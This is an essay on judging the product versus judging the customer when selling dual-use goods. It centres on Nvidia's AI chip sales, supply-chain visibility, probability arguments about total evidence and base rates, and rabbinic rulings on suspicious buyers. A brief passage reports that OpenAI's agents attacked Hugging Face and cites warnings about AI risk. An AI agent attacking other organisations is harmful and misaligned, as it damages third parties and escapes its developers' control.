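# Judging the product or judging the customer in sales of dual-use goods

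## Dual-use goods, their sellers and the market for AI chips

A dual-use good can serve both harmless and seriously harmful ends. Its seller can make a product-level assessment, which looks at what people across the whole market do with the product, or a customer-level assessment, which looks at what a particular buyer will do with it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, gave an answer with elements of both in October 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him in London whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer of artificial intelligence. *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he replied, "It's a hypothetical, but yes." He said he would talk to the company first, because Nvidia does not run other people's companies and there is a limit to how far it judges their use of its technology, which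 he described as "general-purpose."

The "yes" is a judgement about a customer. It means that a developer could behave badly enough for Nvidia to stop selling to it, regardless of what others do with the same chips. "General-purpose" is a judgement about the product, and it would be just as true if Nvidia were selling to the most reckless developer in the world. The remark about other people's companies concerns who is entitled to judge at all.

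Huang was replying aloud to a hypothetical question, so his answer deserves only limited weight. As Bloomberg reported it, the answer included no test for telling an unsafe developer from a safe one. He also resigned as chief executive on 12 November and had the job back on 23 November, so his authority over the company's sales was in doubt for part of that autumn. Still, choosing among customers was not new to Nvidia. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, pointed out that the company already kept a list of approved buyers in parts of Asia.

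### Uses and users

Export law uses "dual-use" in a narrower sense, for goods with both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips raise concern in that sense too, and the United States has required licences for certain chips bound for China since 2022. The wider sense also includes non-military harms, such as an accident in a civilian laboratory that hurts people outside it.

A product's use profile is the share of its total use that goes to each kind of purpose. Suppose a garden shop sells a fertiliser that someone with the right knowledge could turn into a bomb, and 999 of every thousand bags end up on vegetable beds and lawns. The shopkeeper sells it to passers-by without asking questions, and nobody thinks worse of him for it. Then a man asks for ten bags and mentions that he means to blow up the town hall. The use profile is as harmless as before, but the shopkeeper can learn almost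 nothing from it about these ten bags.

The end use of a good is its final use, and the end user is whoever puts it to that use. In the shop example, the end use is the explosion. The end user is probably the man at the counter, but if he is buying for his brother, the brother is the end user and the man is only the buyer. A known buyer is one whose identity and at least some of whose plans the seller knows when agreeing to sell. The man with the ten bags became a known buyer by talking to the shopkeeper. A passer-by who pays cash for one bag is not a known buyer, so the shopkeeper has little to go on except the use profile.

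A shopkeeper can know what a customer plans to do without knowing who he is, as when a stranger announces his purpose, or know who the customer is without knowing his plans, as when most people sell things to their neighbours. Suppliers of computer chips face both situations, usually with several companies between them and the end user.

### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) or descendants of them, and Nvidia is the dominant supplier. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips for computer games, and the company says it invented the GPU in 1999.

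Graphics and AI both need chips that can do many calculations at once. To draw one frame of a game, a computer has to work out the colour of millions of points on a screen, and it can do most of them without waiting for the others. An ordinary processor is good at long sequences of steps that each depend on the last, while a GPU has many small arithmetic units that work side by side. GPUs also suit many scientific problems, in which researchers divide the atmosphere or a molecule into small pieces and apply the same equations to each. ABC News reports that in the early 2010s Nvidia began to hear that researchers at Stanford were using its GPUs for work other than graphics. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and Nvidia then moved its investment towards AI.

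Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large collection of numbers until the model's output on example data comes out right. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition on big tables of numbers, which a chip can split into parts and do at the same time. After training, the numbers stay fixed, and the computer only has to put a new question through them to get an answer. Engineers call this step inference. An accelerator used for training one month can be used the next to answer schoolchildren's questions or sort X-ray images, with different software and no change to the hardware. Huang's description of the technology as general-purpose is therefore fair as an account of the chip, and examining the chip would not show what it was for.

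The split between uses of GPUs is hard to establish and depends on the measure, so anyone who claims that most GPU use is harmless should say what they are counting. Measured by revenue, Nvidia is mainly a data-centre supplier. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, of which $107.6 billion, or about 93 per cent, came from data centres. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* lists the remaining $8.2 billion as "edge computing", which must therefore include any revenue from chips in game players' own machines. A count of GPU owners would presumably look very different, because a game player buys one card and a data centre may hold tens of thousands.

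Revenue from data centres is also a poor stand-in for a use profile, because data centres serve many purposes. A bank's fraud checks would fall under the same heading as a weather forecast or the training of the world's most capable model. Splitting the total by purpose would require knowing how many hours of computing went to each, and the data centres' operators and those who rent from them are best placed to know that.

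The money for AI chips comes from a fairly small group of very large spenders. According to the International Energy Agency, as cited by ABC News, five big technology companies had capital spending of more than $400 billion in 2025, with a further rise of 75 per cent expected for 2026. This spending covers much besides chips. The chips are scarce because few companies can make them and the special memory they need is also in short supply. Huang expects demand to exceed the supply of components for years. A supplier in that position already makes some customers wait, regardless of what it thinks of their plans.

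### From the chip designer to the lab

Nvidia designs chips and sells them mostly to other companies that build them into larger products. Huang described this chain to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, at a hearing about the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. ABP Live's *'Regretfully, I Do Believe'* reports that he said Nvidia sells to computer manufacturers, which combine its chips with parts from other firms and supply finished systems to data centres and cloud companies. A cloud company keeps the machines and rents out time on them. The end user is sometimes a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general AI models.

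Each seller in the chain knows its own customer by name. Whether it knows the final user is another matter:

- Nvidia knows the server builder. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports Huang's testimony that the company requires its direct customers to obey export controls but has very little visibility once they sell the systems on.
- The server builder knows which data-centre operator or cloud company ordered the machines and where to deliver them. It need not know who will rent them.
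- The cloud company knows its account holders. A small renter may be little more than a name and a payment card, while a lab that takes a whole building for years is a customer whose staff the cloud company's engineers deal with regularly.

Renting makes it less clear who the end user is than in the garden shop example. Business Today notes that Chinese companies can rent computing from data centres outside China and so use Nvidia chips without importing any. A chip supplier can therefore confirm that all its chips are at the right address and still not know who is using them.

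Huang told the senators that the smuggled chips came from "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This plausibly explains why a chip designer cannot name the user of a server that changes hands three times and then disappears. The explanation does not apply to the frontier labs. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) describes Nvidia as a major partner and supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic. A server builder and a cloud company may well stand between Nvidia and the racks that one of these labs uses, and the invoices may pass through both, but this does not hide the lab from Nvidia if Nvidia and the lab already deal with each other. The number of links in the supply chain is therefore a poor measure of what the company at the top knows.

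A seller can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer plans to do with the goods, as Nvidia's dealings with a Singapore-based customer called Megaspeed show. Megaspeed was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia visited a data centre in Malaysia where Megaspeed had equipment, and Huang testified that Nvidia came to feel that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. It has not been established whether Megaspeed or its affiliates smuggled anything. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling and was still investigating, and the Justice Department is also investigating.

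Two days before the Senate hearing, Huang met members of the House of Representatives. The Business Times' *'I take full responsibility'* printed his prepared statement, which said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". Diversion is the passing of goods from the declared buyer to someone who may not have them. The claim is about particular customers and what Nvidia believed about them, and it does not rely on the many innocent uses of GPUs. Huang also said that not every sale should be permitted, with national security setting the boundaries and the US government setting the policy. He accepts, at least for exports, that a sale can be wrong because of who is buying, though he would have the government decide which sales to prohibit.

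When the concern is frontier AI, the end user of the chips is the frontier lab, and the end use is developing and running its models. The millions of people who use the lab's products are also using the chips in a loose sense, but they don't choose what the lab trains or how it tests the result.

### The dispute about frontier AI

Sellers of chips have reason to think about a lab's plans because some of the people closest to the work think those plans are unsafe. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* quotes Evan Hubinger, a former head of the Alignment Science organisation at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. His reason was that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue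 what its makers intend, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. If he is right, most of the people in danger have no part in the sale of the chips and never agreed to the risk. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for guardrails and slower development, after reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Huang thinks the fear is exaggerated. He has called such stories "science fiction" and, in the October interview, attributed the worry to the growing pains of young companies. He believes that developers can control AI and deploy it safely, and that AI will be useful for monitoring and containing other AI. In September he told CBS that there was no chance of the world ending by 2030. That directly answers a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia CEO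 says there's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030* that Coxon said the researchers building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Huang's statement only partly answers Hubinger, whose ten-year period extends to 2036.

Both sides also face questions about their motives. Huang suggested that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage", and Nvidia earns more when the labs build faster. Neither interest shows who is right about the danger. Huang does accept some limits on the labs. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, reported him as saying that labs whose experiments are unsafe should close, and that civil and criminal liability already apply to rogue agents.

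Huang and Hubinger disagree sharply about how likely a disaster is, but it is much less clear that they disagree about what would count as evidence about a given sale. Whether a chip seller thinks the risk is tiny or enormous, it has to decide whether to look at what the world does with GPUs or at what a particular lab intends to do with the ones it is buying. Two sellers could agree about that and still disagree about whether to sell.

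## What each assessment measures and how the two are related

A seller who judges a sale by its likely harm must forecast that harm, and the two assessments base the forecast on different information. Let H be the event that a given chip from a supplier's output contributes to serious harm. In a product-level assessment, the seller estimates P(H), the probability of H for a chip picked at random from everything it sells. It weighs that risk against the good the product does and applies the verdict to every sale. In a customer-level assessment, the seller estimates P(H | K), the probability of H given K, where K is everything the seller knows about the buyer and what the buyer will do with the chip. The verdict applies only to that sale.

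Neither definition settles how much risk is too much, or how to compare a small chance of an epidemic with a large chance of a stolen password.

Guidance for companies uses much the same pair of questions, without the symbols. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Products and Services* (2021), by the sustainability consultancy BSR, asks whether a company should sell a product for its intended end use and, separately, "Should the company make this deal with this customer?" The product question is a little narrower than a use profile, which also includes unintended uses. BSR wants companies to answer both questions, and it warns that "high risk" need not mean "no sale", because a country with a poor human rights record may also be one where people would gain most from the product.

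Norway makes a similar distinction when judging the companies in which its state pension fund invests. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) have product-based criteria, which cover makers of weapons that "in normal use, violate fundamental humanitarian principles", such as cluster munitions and chemical weapons. They also have conduct-based criteria, one of which covers selling weapons to states at war that use them in serious and systematic breach of the rules on fighting. Rifles are not on the list of weapons, but a rifle maker could still come under the guidelines because of its customers.

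### What a use profile counts

The use profile of graphics chips changes enormously with what the seller counts.

Peddie's *Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* reports that all makers together shipped 12.5 million graphics boards for personal computers in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over about two years. That whole deal is about a sixth of one quarter's PC board shipments, so by unit count the typical GPU is probably in someone's desktop computer.

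Revenue gives nearly the opposite picture, because data centres bring in most of the money. In Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, gaming is about 7 per cent of revenue, though gamers are presumably most of the buyers.

The nearest public substitute for figures on computing hours is a set of estimates of computing capacity from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. It counts chips in "H100-equivalents", weighting each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI does not break down the remainder, but likely candidates include smaller language-model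 companies, image and sound generation, biology, and the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

Capacity looks different again when counted by owner rather than by user. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the labs that people worry about most, own very little of the hardware they use, so a table of owners would show almost none of their capacity.

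The claim that most GPU use is harmless could therefore be true when measured by units and doubtful when measured by computing capacity, and a seller who chooses the measure can choose a flattering one. The sensible measure depends on the harm in question. Counting units or buyers is about right for a harm like password cracking at home. Counting units is useless for a harm that only a huge training run could produce, because it gives a teenager's graphics card the same weight as a chip in a frontier lab's data centre.

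A company can also sell a large amount of a product that provides only a small share of its income. The coal rules in Norway's guidelines address this by covering any mining company that either earns 30 per cent or more of its income from thermal coal or extracts more than 20 million tonnes of it a year. Without the second threshold, a large mining company could extract any amount of thermal coal and fall outside the rules, provided it earned enough from other products, such as copper.

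### From the market down to the workload

Between the whole market and a single job on a single machine there are several levels at which a seller could make its forecast.

One is the class of buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Another $47.5 billion came from a class that Nvidia calls "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise". This second class includes both a cloud company that might rent most of its machines to one AI lab and a manufacturer that wants to inspect car parts, so it is a poor basis for forecasting harm, although it works well for investors.

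The individual buyer is the next level below the class. Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2026 attribute 22 per cent of total revenue to one direct customer and 14 per cent to another, without naming either. The contract is the next level down, since the same buyer may sign one for a weather service and another for a secret project. AWS's agreement covering 2 million GPUs is a contract in this sense, though the announcement does not identify the end users. The lowest level is the workload, the particular job that the chips do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and development and inference. The two uses could carry quite different risks even though the buyer is the same.

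Advice to companies already mixes these levels. *Downstream due diligence in practice* (2023), from the human rights legal organisation ECCHR, recommends a know-your-customer check before any new business relationship. In this check, the seller verifies who the buyer is and looks for signs of misuse. The paper recommends that it cover risks specific to the sector, product, country and client. A customer-level assessment can only be as specific as the seller's knowledge allows, which is not very specific when the buyer is anonymous.

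### What the average hides

Suppose a supplier sells 1,000,000 chips. Of these, 900,000 go to many ordinary buyers, and each chip has a 0.1 per cent chance of contributing to serious harm. The other 100,000 go to one buyer, and each of those chips has a 20 per cent chance. The supplier should expect 900 harmful chips from the ordinary buyers and 20,000 from the large one, so the market average is 20,900 in 1,000,000, or 2.09 per cent.

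The average risk, 2.09 per cent, is not the risk of any buyer in the example. It understates the risk of the large sale nearly tenfold and overstates that of the others about twentyfold. If the supplier goes by the average and refuses any sale with a risk above 5 per cent, it will sell to everybody, including the buyer whose risk is 20 per cent. If its limit is 1 per cent, it will refuse everybody, including hundreds of thousands of people whose risk is 0.1 per cent.

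The general relation is the law of total probability. Let B₁, B₂ and so on be the buyers, or groups of buyers, and let P(B₁) be the share of all chips that goes to B₁. Then

P(H) = P(B₁) × P(H | B₁) + P(B₂) × P(H | B₂) + …

which in this case is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209. The product-level figure is an average of the customer-level figures, weighted by volume. A seller who has all the customer figures can calculate the product figure from them, but nobody can do the calculation backwards. The average would also be 2.09 per cent if every buyer had exactly that risk, or if one buyer of 20,900 chips were certain to misuse them all and everyone else were blameless.

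The average can also change when the large buyer that causes the concern behaves exactly as before. If the supplier sold nine million more chips to ordinary buyers, the average would drop to about 0.3 per cent, and the product would look seven times safer.

A percentage per chip also does not show whether the chips are likely to do harm together. The ordinary buyers make their decisions separately, so close to 900 scattered chips will probably do harm. The large buyer makes one set of decisions for its whole stock, so its 20 per cent may well mean a four-in-five chance that none of its 100,000 chips does harm and a one-in-five chance that they all do so together. The expected number of harmful chips is still 20,000, but only the large buyer can cause a disaster that needs 100,000 chips working at once.

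### Why the seller should use what it knows

Both numbers are in a sense correct, so the arithmetic does not yet show which one to act on. If one knows only that the supplier made a chip, the risk is 2.09 per cent, but if one also knows that the chip is going to the large buyer, the risk is 20 per cent.

Philosophers of probability have long worried about this, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the history. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave an example in 1931. Somebody draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13, or about 23 per cent. Then you notice a mark on the back, and you know that only 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. A gambler who kept betting at 3/13 would have made no mistake in his sums, yet there seems to be something wrong with him.

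Under Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, one should use all the evidence one has when working out a probability. A. J. Ayer asked what justifies this principle in 1957, while attacking the view that a probability is a fixed logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view, if we estimate a horse's chance of winning knowing only that the champion jockey is riding it, the figure is as true as one based on everything known about the race. Ayer thought the view's defenders could not explain why we would rather bet on the second figure.

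I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", that turned the question into one about decisions. Suppose an agent picks whichever act has the highest expected value, and it can make a free observation before choosing. If it does not look, it has to pick one act to cover every result that the observation might have had. If it does look, it can pick the best act for each result. Write f(j, k) for what act j contributes to the expected value in the case where the observation has result k. Then

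Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

with the informed agent on the left and the uninformed one on the right. The two sides are equal only when one and the same act is best whatever the result. Looking at free evidence can therefore never lower the value that the agent expects, and it raises that value whenever it might change the decision.

If, to use invented prices, each chip brings $1,000 of benefit, each harmful chip does $20,000 of damage, and the supplier counts damage to other people as its own, then a sale is worth making when the risk is below 5 per cent. Going by the average risk of 2.09 per cent, the supplier sells all one million chips, for $1 billion of benefit and $418 million of damage, a net benefit of $582 million. If it uses what it knows about the large buyer, it refuses that sale and keeps the rest, for $900 million of benefit and $18 million of damage, a net benefit of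 $882 million. Knowing about the buyer is therefore worth $300 million. If each harmful chip did only $2,000 of damage, that knowledge would be worth nothing, because the supplier would be right to sell to everyone with or without it.

The assumption about damage to other people matters because Good's proof concerns consistency, and a supplier that cares nothing for strangers violates no theorem by selling to the large buyer. The proof also requires that using the evidence take almost no money or effort. This is usually true of evidence the seller already has, and Good treated existing knowledge as a kind of record that one can consult without expense or effort. Graves (1989) distinguishes using such evidence from acquiring new evidence, which he thinks needs its own argument because it involves the agent's future beliefs.

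The separation has practical consequences for sellers. A shopkeeper who has heard a customer's plan would have to deliberately ignore it to rely on the use profile. One who would have to hire a detective to discover the plan can reasonably consider the fee. A seller may also have a less creditable reason not to look, even when nothing else discourages it, because a court might later hold the seller's knowledge against it.

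Using all of one's evidence is often impossible, though. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Suppes (1966) imagines estimating whether a man called Jones will live another fifteen years. If Jones is a personal acquaintance, Suppes remarks, we may be unable to lay out everything we know about him. A supplier has the same problem with its biggest customers, because its engineers, lawyers and salespeople have each learned things about them over the years that nobody has put together in one place. The principle of total evidence is easier to follow for what plainly matters, such as a customer's announced plans.

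### When other buyers stop mattering

Once the seller knows enough about a buyer, the behaviour of other buyers drops out of the forecast. Philosophers call this screening off. If M stands for what the rest of the market does with the product, then K screens off M from H when

P(H | K, M) = P(H | K).

The man who told the garden shop that he meant to blow up the town hall is a fairly pure case of judging the customer. Suppose the shopkeeper reads that evening that only one bag of fertiliser in a million goes into a bomb, not one in a thousand as he had thought. This should make him less worried about the next stranger who wants a bag, but it gives him no reason to feel better about the man's ten bags.

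Some information about other people still matters, however. The shopkeeper needs to know roughly how often people who announce such plans mean them, which he can only learn from other cases. The 20 per cent for the large chip buyer also needs a source, perhaps what happened when other organisations tried similar things. The seller can safely ignore only the behaviour of buyers who differ from this one in ways it already knows about.

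Screening off can fail because the seller has little information. If a cloud company knows only a renter's name and payment card, K contains almost nothing, and the forecast should stay close to the average for renters of that kind. The forecast moves away from the average as the company learns more.

Resale is another cause of failure. A distributor may be honest, well run and well known to the supplier, and still sell to anyone. In that case, the supplier knows mainly that the distributor will pass the chips on to its customers, and it has to forecast what those customers will do. The supplier can add to K by taking the measures BSR suggests, which are to forbid resale without notice and approval, require the reseller to make its own checks, and void the warranty on goods resold without them.

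Nvidia's accounts suggest that a seller can know something about the customers behind an intermediary. They distinguish direct customers from the indirect customers who buy through them, and makers of AI models appear in both groups. Companies with headquarters in Taiwan, many of which build servers for others, accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from these companies was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. This estimate gives a rough location for those customers but does not identify them.

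The same chip can do training or inference, so the seller should consider everything the buyer might plausibly do with the chips, not just the first planned use. The seller still doesn't need to include the outside market in this forecast. Forecasting is harder when the hardware moves to a different user. xAI built a data centre in Memphis called Colossus 1 and used it for its own models. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A supplier who had carefully studied xAI's plans would still not have assessed what Anthropic would do with the chips.

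Some arrangements keep chips in their stated use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that a lab may have no operational control over some of the computing that runs its models, and so cannot switch it to research. A seller who knows about such an arrangement can rely on the stated use more than a seller who has only the buyer's word.

### How finely to divide

The forecast changes with how detailed K is. This is the reference class problem, which *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) credits to Hans Reichenbach's work of 1949, and for a modern treatment it points to Alan Hájek. Hájek argued in 2007 that there are two problems. The first is to find the true probability of an event apart from any description of it, and this goes away if we accept that a probability is always relative to some condition. The second is to know which condition to act on, and Hájek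 conceded that this one remains.

Suppose a university physics department orders chips for delivery to a port that smugglers often use, and that 0.1 per cent of orders from universities end in misuse, compared with 5 per cent of orders from buyers in that port. The seller cannot work out the rate for university departments in the port from those two numbers. It might lie between them, or it might be higher than both if smugglers there often pose as physicists. The seller would need data on buyers in both classes, and there may have been only three.

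The principle of total evidence favours the narrowest description the seller has, but that description fits only this buyer, so there are no other cases from which to calculate a rate. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* explains that nobody can find, or even verify, a class so uniform that no further division would change the rate, using a finite amount of data. According to the paper, people who make a great many predictions can still use statistics to keep the problem small. A shop with ten million customers, for example, can test whether dividing them in some way predicts anything. This is little help to a supplier with a single customer of a kind that has never existed before. That supplier has to reason from the customer's plans, incentives and past conduct, and its "20 per cent" will be a judgement rather than a measured frequency.

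In practice, a seller can stop dividing buyers or orders into smaller groups when another split could not change its decision. At the prices used above, the supplier would sell only if the risk were below 5 per cent. Splitting the ordinary buyers into game players at 0.05 per cent and film studios at 0.3 per cent is pointless, because the supplier would sell to both. Splitting the large buyer's order might be very useful. If half of the 100,000 chips are for inference, with a 1 per cent risk, and half are for an experiment, with a 39 per cent risk, the average is still 20 per cent, but the supplier could accept the inference half. This works only if the buyer keeps using those chips for inference.

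Some classifications are popular because they take little work. A buyer's nationality is easy to check, for instance, but classifying by it groups very different buyers together.

### What a check can show

A customer-level assessment is only as accurate as the seller's methods of telling buyers apart, and those methods produce errors. Suppose that 1 buyer in 100 will misuse the product, and that the seller's check catches 90 per cent of misusers but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest buyers. Among 10,000 buyers, the results would be as follows.

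| | Misusers | Honest buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of 585 flagged buyers, 90 are misusers, or about 15 per cent. Many people expect a figure closer to 90 per cent. The check catches nearly all misusers, but there are so many honest buyers that the small fraction it wrongly flags outnumbers the misusers it catches. A clean result is more informative than it looks, because it lowers the risk that a buyer is a misuser from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

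The 15 per cent figure depends heavily on how common misuse is among buyers. If 1 buyer in 10 were a misuser, the same flag would be right two times in three, and if 1 in 1,000 were, it would be right less than 2 per cent of the time. One flag is too little evidence to screen off the record of the wider market. A seller that assesses individual customers therefore still needs market data as a starting point, at least until it knows a buyer well.

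Refusing the flagged buyers can be the right policy even if most of them are honest. At the earlier prices, if each buyer takes one chip and each misuser does $20,000 of damage, selling to all 585 flagged buyers would bring $585,000 of benefit and $1.8 million of damage. Refusing them is therefore better, even though it turns away more than five honest people for every misuser. It saves about $120 for each of the 10,000 buyers, so the check is worth running if it costs less than that per buyer. The saving would be smaller if refusing an honest buyer counted as a greater harm than the lost $1,000, as a buyer refused through no fault of his own might reasonably want.

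The seller can also run a second check before it refuses a sale. If the second check is as accurate as the first, applying it to the 585 buyers who failed the first would leave 81 misusers and about 25 honest buyers, so a buyer who failed both would be a misuser about 77 per cent of the time. But 19 of the original 100 misusers would then get through, compared with 10 under a single check. The calculation also assumes that the two checks err independently, and they won't if both rely on the same forged letterhead.

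### When to judge the product

Now let the misusers be 1 in 1,000, which is the risk for the ordinary buyers of chips. Ten thousand buyers would include 10 misusers, and the check would flag 9 of them along with about 500 honest people. Selling to all of those would still do more good than harm at the prices above, so the seller would ignore its own flags, and the check would be worthless even if it were free. An infallible check would be worth only $19 a buyer. In a market like that, a product-level assessment is simply the right method. (At $100,000 of damage per misuser instead of $20,000, it would pay to refuse the flagged buyers again. How rare misuse has to be before a seller can stop checking depends on how bad it is.)

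The two assessments agree most clearly in anonymous mass sales, where the seller knows nothing about the buyer, so K is empty and P(H | K) equals P(H). If sellers tried to fill in K by spending one hour on the buyer of each of the 12.5 million graphics boards that Peddie counted in a single quarter, the work would occupy about 25,000 people full time. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would also put about 600,000 honest buyers under suspicion every three months. BSR concedes that the usual methods of due diligence are not always feasible at high volume, and expects companies that sell similar products to develop common standards instead. High volume is no reason to skip checks on large individual orders, because even a thousand hours spent on the buyer of 100,000 chips would be a trivial expense.

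Design decisions also call for a product-level assessment, because a feature built into every chip affects every buyer. BSR recommends looking for technical limits that would prevent misuse. Suppose a lock costs $15 a chip and halves the damage. If the supplier sells to everyone, the lock costs $15 million and prevents $209 million of damage, so it is worth adding. If the supplier refuses the large buyer, the lock costs $13.5 million and prevents only $9 million of damage, and ordinary customers would be paying for a precaution aimed mainly at a buyer who has already been refused. The supplier has to assess the lock across the whole market, and that market depends on which customers it refuses.

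The same is true of the decision to make the product at all. At $60,000 of damage per harmful chip, a million chips would do about $1.25 billion of harm for $1 billion of benefit, and the supplier should shut the factory. Without the large buyer, the remaining 900,000 would bring $900 million of benefit for $54 million of harm. The product is therefore worth making only if the supplier is willing to refuse that buyer. For some goods, choosing customers would not help. The Norwegian guidelines list chemical weapons by what they do in normal use, so a maker of nerve gas could not get off that list by choosing its customers carefully.

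## Moral arguments about selling to a buyer whose plan is known

Predicting how dangerous a sale is does not settle whether the seller would share the blame for any harm that followed, since the buyer would be the one who did it. Religious jurists argued about this long before governments controlled exports, mostly over sales of farm tools, poultry and grapes.

A shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife to a stranger who says nothing about his plans. Later another man says he is going to kill his brother-in-law tonight, and asks for the same model of knife. Most people would allow the first sale and refuse the second, but their reasons for refusing could differ, and those reasons lead to different decisions when the goods are less simple than a knife.

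### Farm tools in the seventh year

Biblical law requires farmers in the land of Israel to leave their fields unworked every seventh year, when whatever grows by itself belongs to nobody. The Mishnah, a collection of law that rabbis compiled around the year 200, covers what a craftsman may sell during that year. Sefaria's online *Mishnah Sheviit.5.1* lists ploughs, yokes and pickaxes among the forbidden goods but allows sickles and carts. The principle is that a craftsman may not sell a tool that serves only forbidden work, but may sell one that also serves permitted work. Sickles are allowed because people may still cut a little of the ownerless produce.

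Later rabbis also took the buyer into account, although this rule looks like a pure product-level test. According to Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sheviit.5.3*, Rabbi Jonah understood the ban to cover sales to people suspected of breaking the sabbatical year. The discussion concludes that a craftsman may sell if he does not know how observant his customer is.

The quantity ordered could also be evidence of the buyer's plan. A potter may sell a customer up to five oil jars and fifteen wine jars, because that is about what someone needs for produce gathered lawfully. He may sell more to Gentiles and to Jews living abroad, whom the sabbatical law does not bind.

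The schools of Hillel and Shammai, the two main parties among the early rabbis, disagreed about selling a ploughing cow in the seventh year to a buyer suspected of breaking that year's ban on ploughing. Shammai's school forbade the sale, and Hillel's allowed it because the buyer might slaughter the cow. According to the Jerusalem Talmud, people did not usually slaughter plough cattle. Hillel's school evidently did not require the innocent use to be likely, only possible for this buyer.

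The same passage allows a person to lend a measure to a man he knows has a threshing floor, and to change coins for a man he knows has hired workers, although both facts are suspicious in the seventh year. All these dealings become forbidden once the man says outright that he will break the law. A seller may therefore do business with someone he strongly suspects, until that person tells him of the plan.

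The Babylonian Talmud, a later and longer commentary, has a general form of this rule. In Hadran's *Avodah Zarah 15*, Rav Ashi holds that a seller should assign an innocent motive wherever one is possible. In the next story, a hard case for his view, Rabba sold a donkey to a Jew suspected of reselling livestock to gentiles, which the rabbis had forbidden. Abaye objected, and Rabba answered that the man might just as well resell it to a Jew. Abaye then cited a ruling that a seller must treat a suspected reseller like the forbidden buyer himself. Rabba accepted that this buyer's reputation counted for more than the possibility of an innocent resale, and he ran three parasangs, roughly twelve kilometres, after the donkey without catching up.

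### What the customer asks for

*Mishnayos Avodah Zarah Perek 1 Mishnah 5* also lists goods that a Jew may never sell to idol worshippers, including frankincense and white roosters, because worshippers used these specifically for sacrifice. He may sell them other goods if the buyer mentions no purpose, but not if the buyer specifies a forbidden one. Rabbi Judah allowed the sale of a white rooster among roosters of other colours. He also allowed the sale of one on its own if the seller first cut off a toe, since worshippers did not sacrifice defective animals but could still eat them.

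The *Babylonian Talmud* examines how much a request reveals about a buyer's purpose. A seller may sell a white rooster to a customer who calls out "Who has a cock?" but not to one who asks for a white rooster. The rabbis also forbade selling to a customer who announces an idolatrous purpose, even though he may be lying. He might be so attached to idols that he expects everyone else to be, and mention them in the hope of better service. Rav Ashi asked about a customer who requests a mutilated white rooster, which is useless for sacrifice. The man may be harmless, or he may be hoping that the seller has only a perfect one. Rav Ashi also asked about a man who requests a white rooster but accepts a black one. The rabbis left this undecided.

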